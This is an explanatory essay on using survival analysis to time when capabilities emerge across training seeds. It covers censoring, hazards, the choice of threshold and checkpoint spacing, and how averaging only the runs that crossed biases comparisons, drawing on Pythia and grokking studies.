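# Survival analysis of when capabilities emerge across training seeds

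## Training runs, random seeds and the time at which a capability appears

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with waiting times when some of the waits have not ended by the time the data are collected. Statisticians developed it mostly to study deaths and relapses. The same methods apply to the training of neural networks, where the wait is the amount of training before a model first shows a capability, and some models finish training without showing it.

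### Runs, seeds and checkpoints

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training starts from random weights and updates them in steps. In each step, the program draws a batch of examples, measures the network's error on them, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. An epoch is one full pass over the training data. A training run is the whole process for one model, from the first step to the last.

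The main sources of randomness in a training run are the starting weights and the order of the data. Both come from a random number generator, and the seed is the number that initializes the generator. Two runs with the same code, data and settings but different seeds produce different models.

To find out when a model acquired a capability, researchers have to test its checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at known points in training. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides a suitable public collection, made by retraining the Pythia family of small language models with new seeds. Together with the older runs, the collection covers ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Every run lasts 143,000 steps and has 154 checkpoints: one before training, ten at doubling intervals from step 1 to step 512, and then one every 1,000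 steps.

Van der Wal and colleagues found that benchmark accuracy was generally consistent across the seeds of each model size. Two of the 50 runs were outliers, and training error had spiked in both. Agreement between runs on individual questions was only moderate (about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so runs with similar scores still answered many questions differently.

Differences between seeds are easy to see when the test is a single narrow skill. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, used the same Pythia runs to find the step at which each model first continued a repeated sequence correctly. Models of the same size learned this at widely different steps, and some of the smaller ones had not learned it by step 143,000. All ten seeds learned it at 160 million and 410 million parameters,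 and larger models learned it earlier on average.

### Emergence and grokking

The word "emergence" has two uses in this field. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) compare finished models and call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Baherwani and colleagues use the word for something that happens at a particular step within one run, which is the sense that matters for waiting times. If larger models tend to acquire a skill sooner, more of them will have it after any fixed length of training, so part of an apparent size threshold may reflect which runs had time to acquire the skill. Plots of ability against size seldom reveal this. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that such plots usually show one run per size, even where runs of the same size split into clusters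 of success and failure.

Researchers also disagree about whether the jumps are real. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes the objection, raised by Schaeffer and colleagues in 2023, that all-or-nothing scores such as exact match produce sharp jumps while the probability that the model assigns to the right answer improves smoothly. A study of waiting times can leave this question open because it needs only a fixed criterion and the time at which a run first meets it. A doctor can likewise record when a patient's temperature passed 38 degrees even though it rose gradually. If the rise is gradual, however, the recorded time depends heavily on the choice of threshold.

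In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on small tables of arithmetic-like operations. They found that a network could fit its training examples while performing at chance on unseen ones, and then, much later, reach perfect accuracy on those too. This delayed improvement is called grokking. Much of the seed-level evidence on timing comes from grokking experiments, because the networks are small enough that researchers can train hundreds of them.

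Not every sudden gain is grokking. A Pythia run processes 143,000 batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens (word fragments), or about 300 billion tokens. That is roughly the size of its dataset, so the model sees most of its data only once. It has no long period in which it has fitted the training set but does not yet generalize. Its abrupt learning is therefore a different process from grokking, although the same statistics can describe when it happens.

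### How far the outcome varies between runs

Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, gives an unusually clear picture of seed variation because the model is so small. It is a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, with 11,856 parameters. One of its tasks is addition modulo 10, which means adding two digits and keeping the last digit of the sum, so 7 + 5 gives 2. There are only 100 such problems. The model trains on some of them, and Ootani counts a run as a success if its best accuracy on the held-out problems reaches 0.70. Guessing would give about 0.10.

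Ootani plots ten seeds trained with a weight decay of 0.1. Weight decay constantly pulls the weights towards zero and strongly affects grokking. All ten runs generalize, with held-out accuracy staying near chance and then climbing steeply. Although the runs share the same recipe, the epoch at which accuracy climbs ranges from about 320 to about 760.

Ten seeds is a small sample. Ootani reports nine successes in ten in a separate sweep on the same task and weight decay, and 86 in 100 in a larger set. If the true rate is 86%, ten runs will all succeed about 22% of the time (0.86 to the tenth power), so someone who saw only the first ten runs could easily conclude that success was certain. These runs are also a borderline case of grokking, because accuracy on the training problems was only slightly ahead of held-out accuracy.

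The more surprising experiment varied the number of processor threads, which ought to be irrelevant. The thread count affects the order in which a computer adds numbers, and because computers round the results of arithmetic, a different order can change a long sum very slightly. Ootani trained 300 seeds with one thread and again with four, at a weight decay of 0.01, where only about a quarter of runs succeed. The outcome changed for 49 seeds. Held-out accuracy fell from 0.80 to zero for seed 57 and rose from 0.25 to 1.00 for seed 132. Because 21 seeds lost the capability and 28 gained it, the number of successful runs rose only from 74 to 81, well within what chance would produce (p = 0.39). The 95% confidence interval rules out a shift in the success rate of more than about seven percentage points.

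Moving from a CPU to a GPU at a weight decay of 0.1 gave a similar result. Of 100 seeds, 19 changed outcome, and the totals were 86 and 85.

If changing the hardware settings had amounted to drawing a new seed, then with success rates of 74 and 81 in 300, one run would succeed and the other fail in about 115 of the 300 pairs. Ootani saw 49 such pairs, so the seed still had a good deal of influence in the thread experiment. In the GPU experiment, the same reasoning predicts about 25 such pairs in 100, and 19 were observed, so a seed's success on one device is a rather weak predictor of its success on the other.

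So "seed 57 learns modular addition" applies only to that seed on one machine with one thread count. The success rate is reproducible, and the spread of times presumably is too, though Ootani tested only the rate. Ootani concludes that theories of grokking should explain "a distribution over runs, not a representative one". This advice comes from experience. Single runs had suggested that a GPU suppresses grokking and that thread count changes how often it happens, but both effects disappeared when Ootani compared many seeds in pairs.

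Ootani says it is an open question whether rounding error has such a large effect in large models. Seed variation can also be much smaller. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) reports ten grokking configurations with five seeds each, in which the standard deviation of the grokking time was typically 8% of its mean. It reached 18% in a configuration close to the boundary where grokking stops happening, where chance could determine whether a run grokked within its 150,000 steps. But the case for treating emergence time as a distribution doesn't depend on rounding error or on any one toy model, because the Pythia runs also differ in timing and the size of the spread can't be measured from a single run.

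### Survival, hazard and the emergence time

Describing such a distribution requires a criterion for having the capability, such as a held-out accuracy of at least 0.70. The crossing is the event that a run first meets the criterion, and the emergence time T is the amount of training at which that happens. Time zero also needs a precise definition, as Chen (2024) insists in *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes*. Ootani, for example, counts epochs from the start of the arithmetic training, although the model had already been briefly pretrained on ordinary text.

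The survival function is the probability that a run has not crossed by t:

S(t) = P(T > t)

The survival curve starts at 1 and can only fall. Its name comes from the study of mortality, but Chen notes that the event need not be a death and the "time" need not be literal time, so we can use training steps. A run "survives" until it gains the capability, so a curve that drops early means the capability appears early.

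Two other functions describe the rate of crossing, and they differ in what they divide by. The density f(t) is the rate of crossing at t as a share of all the runs that started. The hazard h(t) is the rate among only those runs that have not yet crossed:

h(t) = f(t) / S(t)

If 20 of 100 runs cross the threshold in the first 10,000 steps and 8 more cross in the next 1,000, the density over those 1,000 steps is 8 in 100, or 0.08 per thousand steps. The hazard is roughly 8 in 80, or 0.10 per thousand steps, because only 80 runs had yet to cross. The two are close early on, but they differ more as fewer runs remain. If the same 8 crossings came when only 16 runs had yet to cross, the density would still be 0.08, but the hazard would be roughly 0.50. The hazard is more useful to someone watching a live run, because they already know that the model hasn't crossed so far.

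Adding up the hazard from the start of training to t gives the cumulative hazard, H(t). It determines the survival function completely. Survival falls at the rate at which runs cross, which is the hazard times the share still waiting, so dS/dt = −h(t)S(t). Dividing by S(t) turns the left side into the derivative of log S(t). Integrating from zero, where S = 1 and its logarithm is 0, gives log S(t) = −H(t), and therefore

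S(t) = exp(−H(t))

With a constant hazard of 0.10 per thousand steps, the cumulative hazard H reaches 1 after 10,000 steps. S is then 0.37, so more than a third of the runs have not yet shown the capability. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003), a tutorial for cancer researchers, suggests thinking of H(t) as the number of events expected per individual by time t if the event could happen repeatedly. An average of one event per run would still leave many runs with none, because others would have more than one.

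### What an unfinished run still tells

Training logs rarely give T exactly. They give limits on it, and the statistical term for this is censoring.

The most common kind of censoring is right-censoring. If a Pythia run reaches step 143,000 without performing the repetition task, we know only that T, the time at which the capability appears, is greater than 143,000. The point at which observation stops is the run's horizon, C.

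Interval-censoring comes from the gaps between checkpoints. If a model fails the test at step 57,000 and passes at step 58,000, it crossed the passing threshold somewhere in between. Baherwani and colleagues record the midpoint, here 57,500, which is off by at most 500 steps.

Left-censoring occurs when a run already passes the first available test. For example, if an outside evaluator receives checkpoints only from step 20,000 onwards and the first one has the capability, the evaluator learns that T is at most 20,000.

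A right-censored run, one that stops before the capability appears, still provides information about emergence time. Suppose three of ten runs cross the threshold before step 20,000 and the other seven reach that step without crossing. The median emergence time is then above 20,000, but leaving out the seven unfinished runs would put it below 20,000. Survival methods such as the Kaplan–Meier estimator, the standard way to draw a survival curve from incomplete data, count each run for as long as it is under observation. These methods assume that the reason a run stops is unrelated to its prospects, a condition that Clark and colleagues call noninformative censoring. Researchers meet this condition if they fix the training budget in advance, but violate it if they stop runs because they look hopeless.

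More familiar methods cannot represent a value like "greater than 20,000". *DeepSurv*, a 2018 paper on predicting patients' outcomes, notes that analysts who use standard regression typically discard right-censored cases, which can bias the model. Some grokking research also discards them. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026), which compares the timing of internal changes with the timing of generalization, includes only runs that grokked in its statistical tests. This excluded no runs on the two further arithmetic tasks in its replication, because all 15 seeds grokked on each. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) shows a simple way to include failed runs. It reports the mean over successful runs with the number of successes, and also a mean over all runs, in which any run that did not cross the threshold is assigned the common horizon of 50,000 epochs.

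Excluding runs that don't generalize before training ends can discard most of the data. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (Lin and Wang, 2026) studies how brief changes in weight decay shift the time of generalization. For the main task, Lin and Wang trained 1,000 seeds for 10,000 epochs each, and 177 finished with a test accuracy of at least 95%. Of these, 105 also had the long plateau and sharp rise that the experiment required, and the first 30 were analyzed. This selection suits the experiment, because each chosen run had to branch into thousands of altered copies, and a run that never generalizes has no generalization time to shift. But the 30 runs don't represent emergence times across all seeds, because they include only runs that generalized within 10,000 epochs, some of them barely. Their main example first reached 95% at about epoch 9,625, so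 a run just 4% slower would have been excluded.

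## Turning a training log into an emergence time

For each run, a survival analysis needs the last checkpoint that failed the test, the first that passed, and whether the run passed at all. For a run that never passed, it needs only the horizon. Getting these values from a training log takes several decisions, which researchers often describe only in an appendix. These decisions can change an emergence time by a factor of ten or reduce the number of runs counted as passing from ten to seven.

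### Dating the crossing in the Pythia runs

Baherwani and colleagues searched for crossings in all 50 small Pythia runs. Each test is a single prompt. In the copying task, the model receives a string followed by the same string without its last token, and has to produce the missing token. For example, given the numbers 1 to 9 followed by 1 to 8, it has to produce 9. In other prompts, it has to finish a word that appeared earlier in the text, continue a numbered list, or identify which of two people in a sentence is receiving something. The model passes if it gives the correct token a higher probability than any other.

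A binary search for a run's emergence time begins with the final checkpoint, at step 143,000. A run that fails there counts as never having acquired the skill. If it passes, the search tests a checkpoint near the middle of training, keeps the half that must contain the change from failing to passing, and repeats. About eight tests are enough to find two neighboring checkpoints, out of 154, where the first fails and the second passes. The emergence time is the midpoint between them.

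The earlier result that larger models learn to repeat a sequence sooner on average comes from the copying task. The other tasks differ in difficulty. Even small models learn to finish the repeated word fairly early, but at around 124 million parameters most seeds often still have not learned the two-person task.

Baherwani and colleagues draw a line through the average for each model size and mark failed runs with grey crosses, but they don't say whether the averages include the failed runs, or at what value. Leaving those runs out would make the small models look faster than they are, and so would counting them as emerging at step 143,000. The direction of the copying result still holds because the two largest models have no failed runs, but it is uncertain how large their advantage is.

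Baherwani and colleagues also looked at what changes inside the model at the crossing. A transformer contains many attention heads, each of which sets how much every token draws on each earlier token. One head at a time, they replaced the attention pattern in the last failing checkpoint with the pattern from the first passing checkpoint and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. They ranked the heads by this increase, then transplanted the top 16 patterns together, which recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints. In the copying task, one of these heads attends to the previous token and another to the token that the model has to copy.

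So the failing model could already do most of the task once its attention pointed to the right place. The experiment identifies the last thing the model lacked, but it doesn't explain why one seed took tens of thousands of steps longer than another to reach that point. The two checkpoints are usually only 1,000 steps apart, and the researchers chose the 16 heads for their effect on the same prompt.

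### Where the search can go wrong

The halving search works only if a run never loses the skill after gaining it. Baherwani and colleagues report that they verified this, but they give no details. Details would help because van der Wal and colleagues found that benchmark accuracy in the same runs drops between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size except 410 million parameters, with the largest drops in the smallest models. They measured the drop in benchmark averages rather than on single prompts, so it doesn't prove that any run forgot how to copy, but the failures to copy are also in the small models. A run that learned to copy at step 30,000 and lost the skill before step 143,000 would be recorded as never crossing.

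If a run loses and regains the skill, the search still finds a failing checkpoint followed by a passing one, but perhaps not the earliest such pair. Suppose a run passes from step 20,000 to 30,000, fails until 90,000, and passes from then on. The first test, near step 66,000, fails, so the search moves later and reports 90,000. Such errors can only make the crossing look later than it was. Testing every checkpoint in a handful of runs would show how common they are.

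Different prompts for the same task also cross at different times, which is why Baherwani and colleagues used one prompt per task. When they compared several copying prompts at 410 million parameters, they could include only the seeds that had solved all of them, and their table lists seven. The same ten runs therefore give ten crossings if the model must solve one prompt and seven if it must solve all of them. Either criterion is defensible, but a time measured on one prompt may be a poor guide to when the model could copy in general.

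### Choosing the criterion

The program that marks the answers is also part of the criterion. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports an extreme case from language models trained on mathematics problems with random rewards. Fifteen of these runs finished at 50% accuracy or better under a lenient rule for finding the answer in the model's text. All 15 scored below 50% under a strict rule that accepted only an answer on a line of its own, so a 50% threshold would give 15 crossings under the lenient rule and none under the strict one.

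A fixed accuracy threshold works better than one set relative to each model's own best score, which some researchers use. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compares definitions of emergence by how closely pairs of models agree on the order in which tasks emerge. Over 36 pairs, the average correlation is 0.86 with a fixed threshold of 50% accuracy, 0.79 when 80% accuracy must hold for three checkpoints, and 0.53 with a threshold at half of each model's best score. One likely reason for the low figure is that a task counts as emerged at 5% accuracy if the model's best score is only 10%. A relative threshold also can't be applied during a live run, because nobody knows the best score until training ends.

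Any fixed threshold is somewhat arbitrary, so it is sensible to check whether the results hold at others. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) defines acquisition as at least 50% accuracy at three consecutive checkpoints, then repeats the analysis with thresholds from 30% to 70% and with windows of five and ten checkpoints. Its main finding, that an internal change precedes the acquisition of hard tasks, held in every variation. On easy tasks, the order sometimes depended on the threshold, because a lower threshold can place acquisition before the internal change.

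### First crossings and lasting ones

Requiring several consecutive passes protects against lucky scores, and in some runs it makes the recorded emergence time much later. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, trained small transformers to track how deeply parentheses are nested, using only 50 training sequences. The criterion was 98% test accuracy at three consecutive evaluations. At the highest learning rate, accuracy crossed the 98% line 80 to 87 times in each run. One seed first reached 98% at step 900 but didn't hold it for three evaluations until step 11,900.

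That one seed also changes how two learning rates compare. Xu reports a mean of about 6,200 steps at the highest learning rate and 4,900 at a rate one-tenth as large, and attributes the slowdown mainly to this run. If the run's first crossing were counted instead, the mean at the highest rate would be at most 2,500 steps.

The amount of training that a streak of passes covers depends on the spacing between evaluations. Three evaluations 100 steps apart cover 200 steps, while three Pythia checkpoints 1,000 steps apart cover 2,000. Requiring three consecutive passes also means that observation effectively ends two evaluations before training does, because a run that first passes at either of its last two evaluations cannot complete the streak.

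Even a long streak doesn't guarantee that the capability will last. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi, 2026) studied addition modulo 113 and dated grokking by the first of five consecutive evaluations at 95% accuracy or more. It compared Muon and AdamW, two algorithms for updating the weights. All nine Muon configurations grokked and later fell below 95%, one of them to 0.78%. Four of the seven AdamW configurations that grokked also fell below 95%.

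The relapses can be short. In one continued run, accuracy collapsed around step 44,700, fell as low as 17%, and was back at 100% by step 46,000. They can also be frequent. With the Muon settings that Janati and colleagues chose for closer study, accuracy in each of five seeds was below 95% at 137 to 321 evaluations. With one evaluation per 100 steps over 100,000 steps, that is roughly one in seven to one in three of the evaluations after grokking. Judging success only at the final checkpoint could easily lead a researcher to record such a run as a failure.

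### Relapse as a separate event

If a crossing counted only when the capability never disappeared again, extending the training could delete a crossing already in the record, because a longer run gives the capability more time to be lost.

It is better to record a relapse as a separate event. Time to relapse is measured from the crossing, only runs that have crossed are at risk, and a run that finishes training without relapsing is right-censored. A further experiment by Janati and colleagues supports treating the two events separately. They continued five runs that had already grokked from step 6,000 in two ways. All five collapsed with the standard calculation of the training error, but none did through step 100,000 with a version less vulnerable to rounding. The two continuations of each run had the same emergence time and differed only in their risk of relapse.

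A model can also keep the underlying knowledge after its accuracy falls. At selected collapsed checkpoints in the original runs, Janati and colleagues fitted a new final layer to the model's internal activations, using only the training examples, and recovered at least 98% test accuracy. I therefore expect the first crossing to matter most for a dangerous capability, even if accuracy soon falls again, because a developer can release any saved checkpoint and the skill may be easy to restore.

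### Whether the threshold creates the jump

There is also the objection, mentioned earlier, that all-or-nothing scoring creates the sudden change. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, set it out with a simple model. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and an answer counts only when all L tokens are right, then its score is about p multiplied by itself L times:

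exact-match accuracy ≈ p^L

They applied this to models of different sizes, but the arithmetic is the same for one model during training. Suppose p rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 over 100,000 steps. The emergence time then depends heavily on the length of the answer:

| Tokens in the answer | Exact match reaches 50% | Time taken to go from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | step 50,000 | 80,000 steps |
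| 5 | step 87,000 | 35,000 steps |
| 20 | step 97,000 | 10,000 steps |

When an answer counts only if every token is correct, the same steady improvement looks later and more sudden for longer answers. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grading. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens, the jumps became smooth curves. Some of the apparent zeros came from using too few test questions, and with more questions the smaller models scored above chance.

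The choice of metric explains many published jumps, but probably not all. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) points to tasks, including modular arithmetic, where the jump remains even with a different metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that accuracy and two continuous scores all begin to improve at about the same level of pretraining loss, the model's error at predicting text.

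In the Pythia runs, Baherwani and colleagues found that the probability of the correct token stays very small and then jumps between neighboring checkpoints. This is good evidence of a fast change, but the probability could rise from one in a million to one in a thousand before the jump and still be "very small". Only a logarithmic scale would reveal that rise. The patching experiment is more convincing because it connects the jump to particular attention patterns.

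Zhao and colleagues tested a related claim across seeds by randomly resetting the last attention layer and output layer of a small language model 80 times and continuing to train each copy. On multiple-choice questions, the copies split into a successful group and a failed one. The split was still statistically significant when they replaced accuracy with a continuous loss, so a threshold can't have produced it. However, they measured performance at the end of training, so the result supports the distinction between runs that crossed the threshold and runs that didn't more than it supports any particular emergence time.

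Survival analysis requires an event, so even a continuous metric needs a threshold. With a continuous metric, though, researchers can calculate T at several thresholds, such as probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and compare the shifts in T with the differences between seeds. If changing the threshold shifts T by 1,000 steps in every run while the seeds are 50,000 steps apart, the choice of threshold hardly matters. But if changing it reorders the runs, the times depend largely on the threshold. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends similar checks that vary the prompts and separate easy questions from hard ones.

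The most-likely-token criterion has no fixed probability threshold. A correct token with a probability of 0.40 fails if a wrong one has 0.45, but a correct token with a probability of 0.20 passes if every other token has less.

### Choosing the clock

Emergence time is usually measured in training steps, but measuring it in compute can reverse a comparison between model sizes. A Pythia step processes about 2.1 million tokens at every model size, so steps and tokens rank the runs identically. The compute needed to process a token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so a step at 410 million parameters takes about 29 times as much compute as one at 14 million. If the small model crosses the threshold at step 100,000 and the large one at step 10,000, the large model needs a tenth as many steps but about three times as much compute.

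The starting point needs the same care. In a smaller experiment, Baherwani and colleagues first trained some 160-million-parameter models on synthetic patterns, then on ordinary text for 5,000 steps. One version of the first stage used 164 million tokens, less than 2% of the 10 billion tokens of text that followed. But it used small batches and took 5,000 steps, so it doubled the number of training steps. The researchers counted the additional tokens and still found that the repeated-word skill tended to appear earlier, although they had only four seeds.

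Pretraining loss is another possible clock, given the evidence that some abilities appear at a particular loss. It may help put models of different sizes on a common scale, but it is less promising for studying differences between seeds. Zhao and colleagues found that training loss formed one smooth cluster across their 80 copies even where the multiple-choice results split into two. Loss can also go up during training, so a model can reach the same loss more than once. For forecasting, tokens or compute are usually more practical, because developers plan their budgets in those units and can convert them to calendar dates.

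### How closely spaced the checkpoints are

No analysis can date a crossing more precisely than the gap between tests. Public models vary widely in this respect:

| Runs | Gap | Share of the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, after step 1,000 | 2.1 billion tokens | 0.7% |
| OLMo-3-7B | about 4 billion tokens | 0.07% |
| Apertus-8B | about 210 billion tokens | 1.4% |

A 1,000-step gap matters much more for an early crossing than for a late one. An uncertainty of 500 steps either way is 33% at step 1,500 but less than 1% at step 57,500, so for early crossings it is important to use the whole interval in the estimate instead of its midpoint.

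This affects induction, the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, which is one of the most studied capabilities. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) found that all the Pythia models he examined acquire induction at the same token count, and concluded that public checkpoints can't test forecasts for individual seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues place the change near step 1,000, where the nearest saved checkpoints are at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000. Two seeds that acquired induction at steps 1,100 and 1,900 would both be recorded as acquiring it between steps 1,000 and 2,000. In 30 small transformers that Howe trained, a precursor appeared a median of 975 steps before induction, a lead that could fall entirely between two Pythia checkpoints.

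Researchers may also test only some of the saved checkpoints. To reduce computation, van der Wal and colleagues ran their benchmarks on only every tenth checkpoint for most of training. Those scores are 10,000 steps apart, even though the checkpoints in between are publicly available.

The difference between the other two suites is clearest in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026), which looked for the same event in both. The researchers searched for directions in a model's internal activations that correspond to traits such as malice or flattery. Adding such a direction to the activations strengthens the trait in the model's output. In OLMo-3, the method failed at 8.4 billion tokens and first worked at the next checkpoint they tried, at about 13 billion tokens, or 0.22% of training. In Apertus, it already worked at the first available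 checkpoint, at 210 billion tokens.

The Apertus result is left-censored, so its correct entry is an interval from 0 to 210 billion tokens. The emergence time could be as early as in OLMo-3 or more than ten times later. The emergence times in Moskvoretskii et al. are upper bounds on the waiting time T, although the paper describes them as lower bounds. The directions may have formed before the first successful test, and the method can't find them until the model writes coherent text.

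## How leaving out the runs that never crossed biases timing estimates

Runs that never crossed have no emergence time to average, so researchers often leave them out and report the conditional mean, which is the average over only the runs that crossed. This measures how long the successful runs took, but it underestimates how long the capability takes to appear whenever some of the other runs would have crossed after the horizon.

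The conditional mean estimates E[T | T ≤ C], the expected emergence time given that the crossing came by the horizon C. No time later than C can enter the average, so it can't exceed C, however slow the recipe is. To find the size of the error, let p be the share of runs that cross by C. The true mean combines the runs that cross in time with those that don't:

E[T] = p × E[T | T ≤ C] + (1 − p) × E[T | T > C]

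Subtracting the conditional mean from both sides gives the shortfall:

E[T] − E[T | T ≤ C] = (1 − p) × (E[T | T > C] − E[T | T ≤ C])

The error in the average crossing time equals the share of runs left out times how much later those runs would cross, on average, than the runs that were kept. This error doesn't depend on the number of seeds, so training a thousand seeds instead of ten makes the estimate more precise without reducing the bias.

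The formula becomes simpler with a constant hazard λ, for which the true mean is 1/λ. A run that reaches C without crossing then still has an average of 1/λ to wait, because a constant hazard doesn't depend on how long the run has already waited. So E[T | T > C] is C + 1/λ. The share that crosses in time is p = 1 − exp(−λC), and substituting both gives

E[T | T ≤ C] = 1/λ − C/(exp(λC) − 1)

The conditional mean is always below C/2. It is close to C/2 when crossings are rare, because they are spread almost evenly between 0 and C. It falls further when crossings are common, because fewer runs remain to cross later, so a larger share of the crossings come early. A capability that takes a hundred horizons to appear on average would still have a conditional mean of about half a horizon.

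The formula gives these values for the Pythia horizon of 143,000 steps. The last column is the restricted mean, the average of min(T, C) over all runs, with a run that hasn't crossed counted as 143,000 steps.

| True mean | Runs that cross in time | Conditional mean | Restricted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 94% | 41,000 | 47,000 |
| 100,000 | 76% | 55,000 | 76,000 |
| 200,000 | 51% | 63,000 | 102,000 |
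| 1,000,000 | 13% | 70,000 | 133,000 |

Leaving out the runs that never crossed makes differences in mean crossing time look smaller. A fourfold difference, between true means of 50,000 and 200,000, looks like a 1.5-fold one, and a twentyfold difference, between 50,000 and 1,000,000, looks like a 1.7-fold one. The spread between seeds also looks smaller. When the true mean is 200,000, the standard deviation is also 200,000, but it is only about 41,000 among the runs that cross in time.

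The restricted mean is the average amount of training, up to C, that a run goes through before it has the capability. It does better than the conditional mean, with a ratio of 2.2 for the fourfold difference, but that ratio is still too low because training after C isn't counted. The restricted mean also includes every run, while the conditional mean includes only the runs that crossed, and that fraction differs between recipes.

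The conditional mean and the restricted mean both depend on the horizon. If the recipe with a true mean of 200,000 had twice the training budget, its conditional mean would rise from 63,000 to 110,000, so the same recipe would look almost twice as slow. Restricted means are comparable if they share a horizon, but conditional means can still mislead.

### How a slower recipe can look faster

In a hypothetical example, recipe B takes exactly 1.5 times as long as recipe A to cross the threshold for every seed, and training stops at 100,000 steps.

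| Seed | Recipe A | Recipe B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| 2 | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| 3 | 70,000 | not by 100,000 (would be 105,000) |
| 4 | 80,000 | not by 100,000 (would be 120,000) |
| 5 | 90,000 | not by 100,000 (would be 135,000) |
| Conditional mean | 60,000 | 45,000 |
| Restricted mean | 60,000 | 78,000 |
| True mean | 60,000 | 90,000 |

Recipe B is 50% slower, but its conditional mean, the average crossing time among runs that crossed, is 25% lower. The slowdown pushed the three late crossings past the horizon, so only the two early ones were averaged. Under a constant hazard, the conditional mean always rises with the true mean, so a ranking could reverse like this only by chance. The reversal here depends on the late crossings being clustered just inside the horizon before the slowdown.

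### What happened in 960 grokking runs

The same reversal appears in real data. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, by Hampton, Khan and Khan, reports 960 runs of small transformers on modular arithmetic. A run crosses when its held-out accuracy first exceeds 95%. In nearly all the runs, the researchers tested accuracy every 200 epochs for up to 50,000 epochs. They compared a plain baseline with a configuration called Sphere+Fourier, which rescales the model's internal vectors to length 1 each time the model updates them and starts from wave-like representations of the numbers. It also changes how the model computes its outputs and removes weight decay.

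Their main comparison had 25 runs of each kind, all trained to the full 50,000 epochs:

| Configuration | Crossed | Conditional mean | Restricted mean | Fell back at least once | Above 95% at the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, one layer | 8 | 37,350 | 45,952 | 0 | 8 |
| Sphere+Fourier, one layer | 25 | 768 | 768 | 1 | 25 |
| Baseline, two layers | 25 | 18,368 | 18,368 | 22 | 23 |
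| Sphere+Fourier, two layers | 25 | 1,608 | 1,608 | 7 | 20 |

The two means differ only for the one-layer baseline, because only it has censored runs. Its restricted mean is 45,952 epochs. The eight runs that crossed average 37,350 epochs and contribute 298,800, the 17 censored runs contribute 50,000 each, or 850,000, and the total is divided by 25.

The conditional mean of 37,350 is also well above half the horizon, which could happen only by chance under a constant hazard. The baseline's hazard was probably low at first and rose later, so the constant-hazard formula would correct this average poorly. Predicting what the other 17 runs would have done after epoch 50,000 is a separate problem.

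A study that counts only the runs that finish above the 95% threshold also loses crossings, as the last column shows. With two layers, Sphere+Fourier crossed much sooner than the baseline and fewer of its runs fell back, but fewer finished above the threshold. Such a study would discard five Sphere+Fourier crossings and two baseline crossings.

In a separate experiment, Hampton, Khan and Khan switched four components on or off (the rescaling of internal vectors, two changes to how the model computes its outputs, and weight decay) and trained ten seeds in each of the 16 combinations. With weight decay on and both output changes off, two of ten runs crossed without rescaling, at a mean of 44,100 epochs, and all ten crossed with it, at a mean of 4,500. The paper reports the ratio of these conditional means, 9.8. The restricted means are 48,820 and 4,500, a ratio of about 10.8.

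The two ratios are close only because both slow crossings came near the horizon, so counting the other eight runs as 50,000 changed the average very little. Both ratios are too low, and 10.8 is a lower bound for these 20 runs. All ten rescaled runs crossed, so 4,500 is their actual average, but the average for the other ten is at least 48,820 and has no known upper limit. If the eight unfinished runs had crossed at 100,000 epochs on average, the ratio would be about 20, and if even one would never have crossed, the ratio would have no finite value.

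Using conditional means can also exclude whole comparisons. Hampton, Khan and Khan report that runs without rescaling took 8 to 37 times as long to cross, based on the four comparisons with weight decay, where at least one run crossed on each side. Without weight decay, no run crossed unless the vectors were rescaled, so the ratio can't be calculated. In one comparison without weight decay, all ten runs with rescaling crossed, at a mean of 1,240 epochs, and none crossed without it. The ratio of restricted means there is 40, which is above the reported range and is only a lower bound.

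The reversals appear when the researchers vary the number of layers. At four of the 13 depths they tried, the conditional mean favors Sphere+Fourier and the restricted mean favors the baseline:

| Layers | Baseline: crossed, conditional, restricted | Sphere+Fourier: crossed, conditional, restricted |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 of 10, 13,060, 13,060 | 3 of 10, 3,667, 36,100 |
| 7 | 10 of 10, 9,660, 9,660 | 7 of 10, 9,143, 21,400 |
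| 8 | 9 of 10, 8,267, 12,440 | 3 of 10, 7,533, 37,260 |
| 9 | 9 of 10, 14,378, 17,940 | 2 of 10, 3,800, 40,760 |

At three layers, Sphere+Fourier looks more than three times as fast if we ignore the seven runs that failed. Hampton, Khan and Khan avoid this mistake because they print the number of crossings beside each point in their plot and conclude that the configuration is unreliable in deeper models. Someone who copied only the times into a comparison of methods would overstate the configuration's speed.

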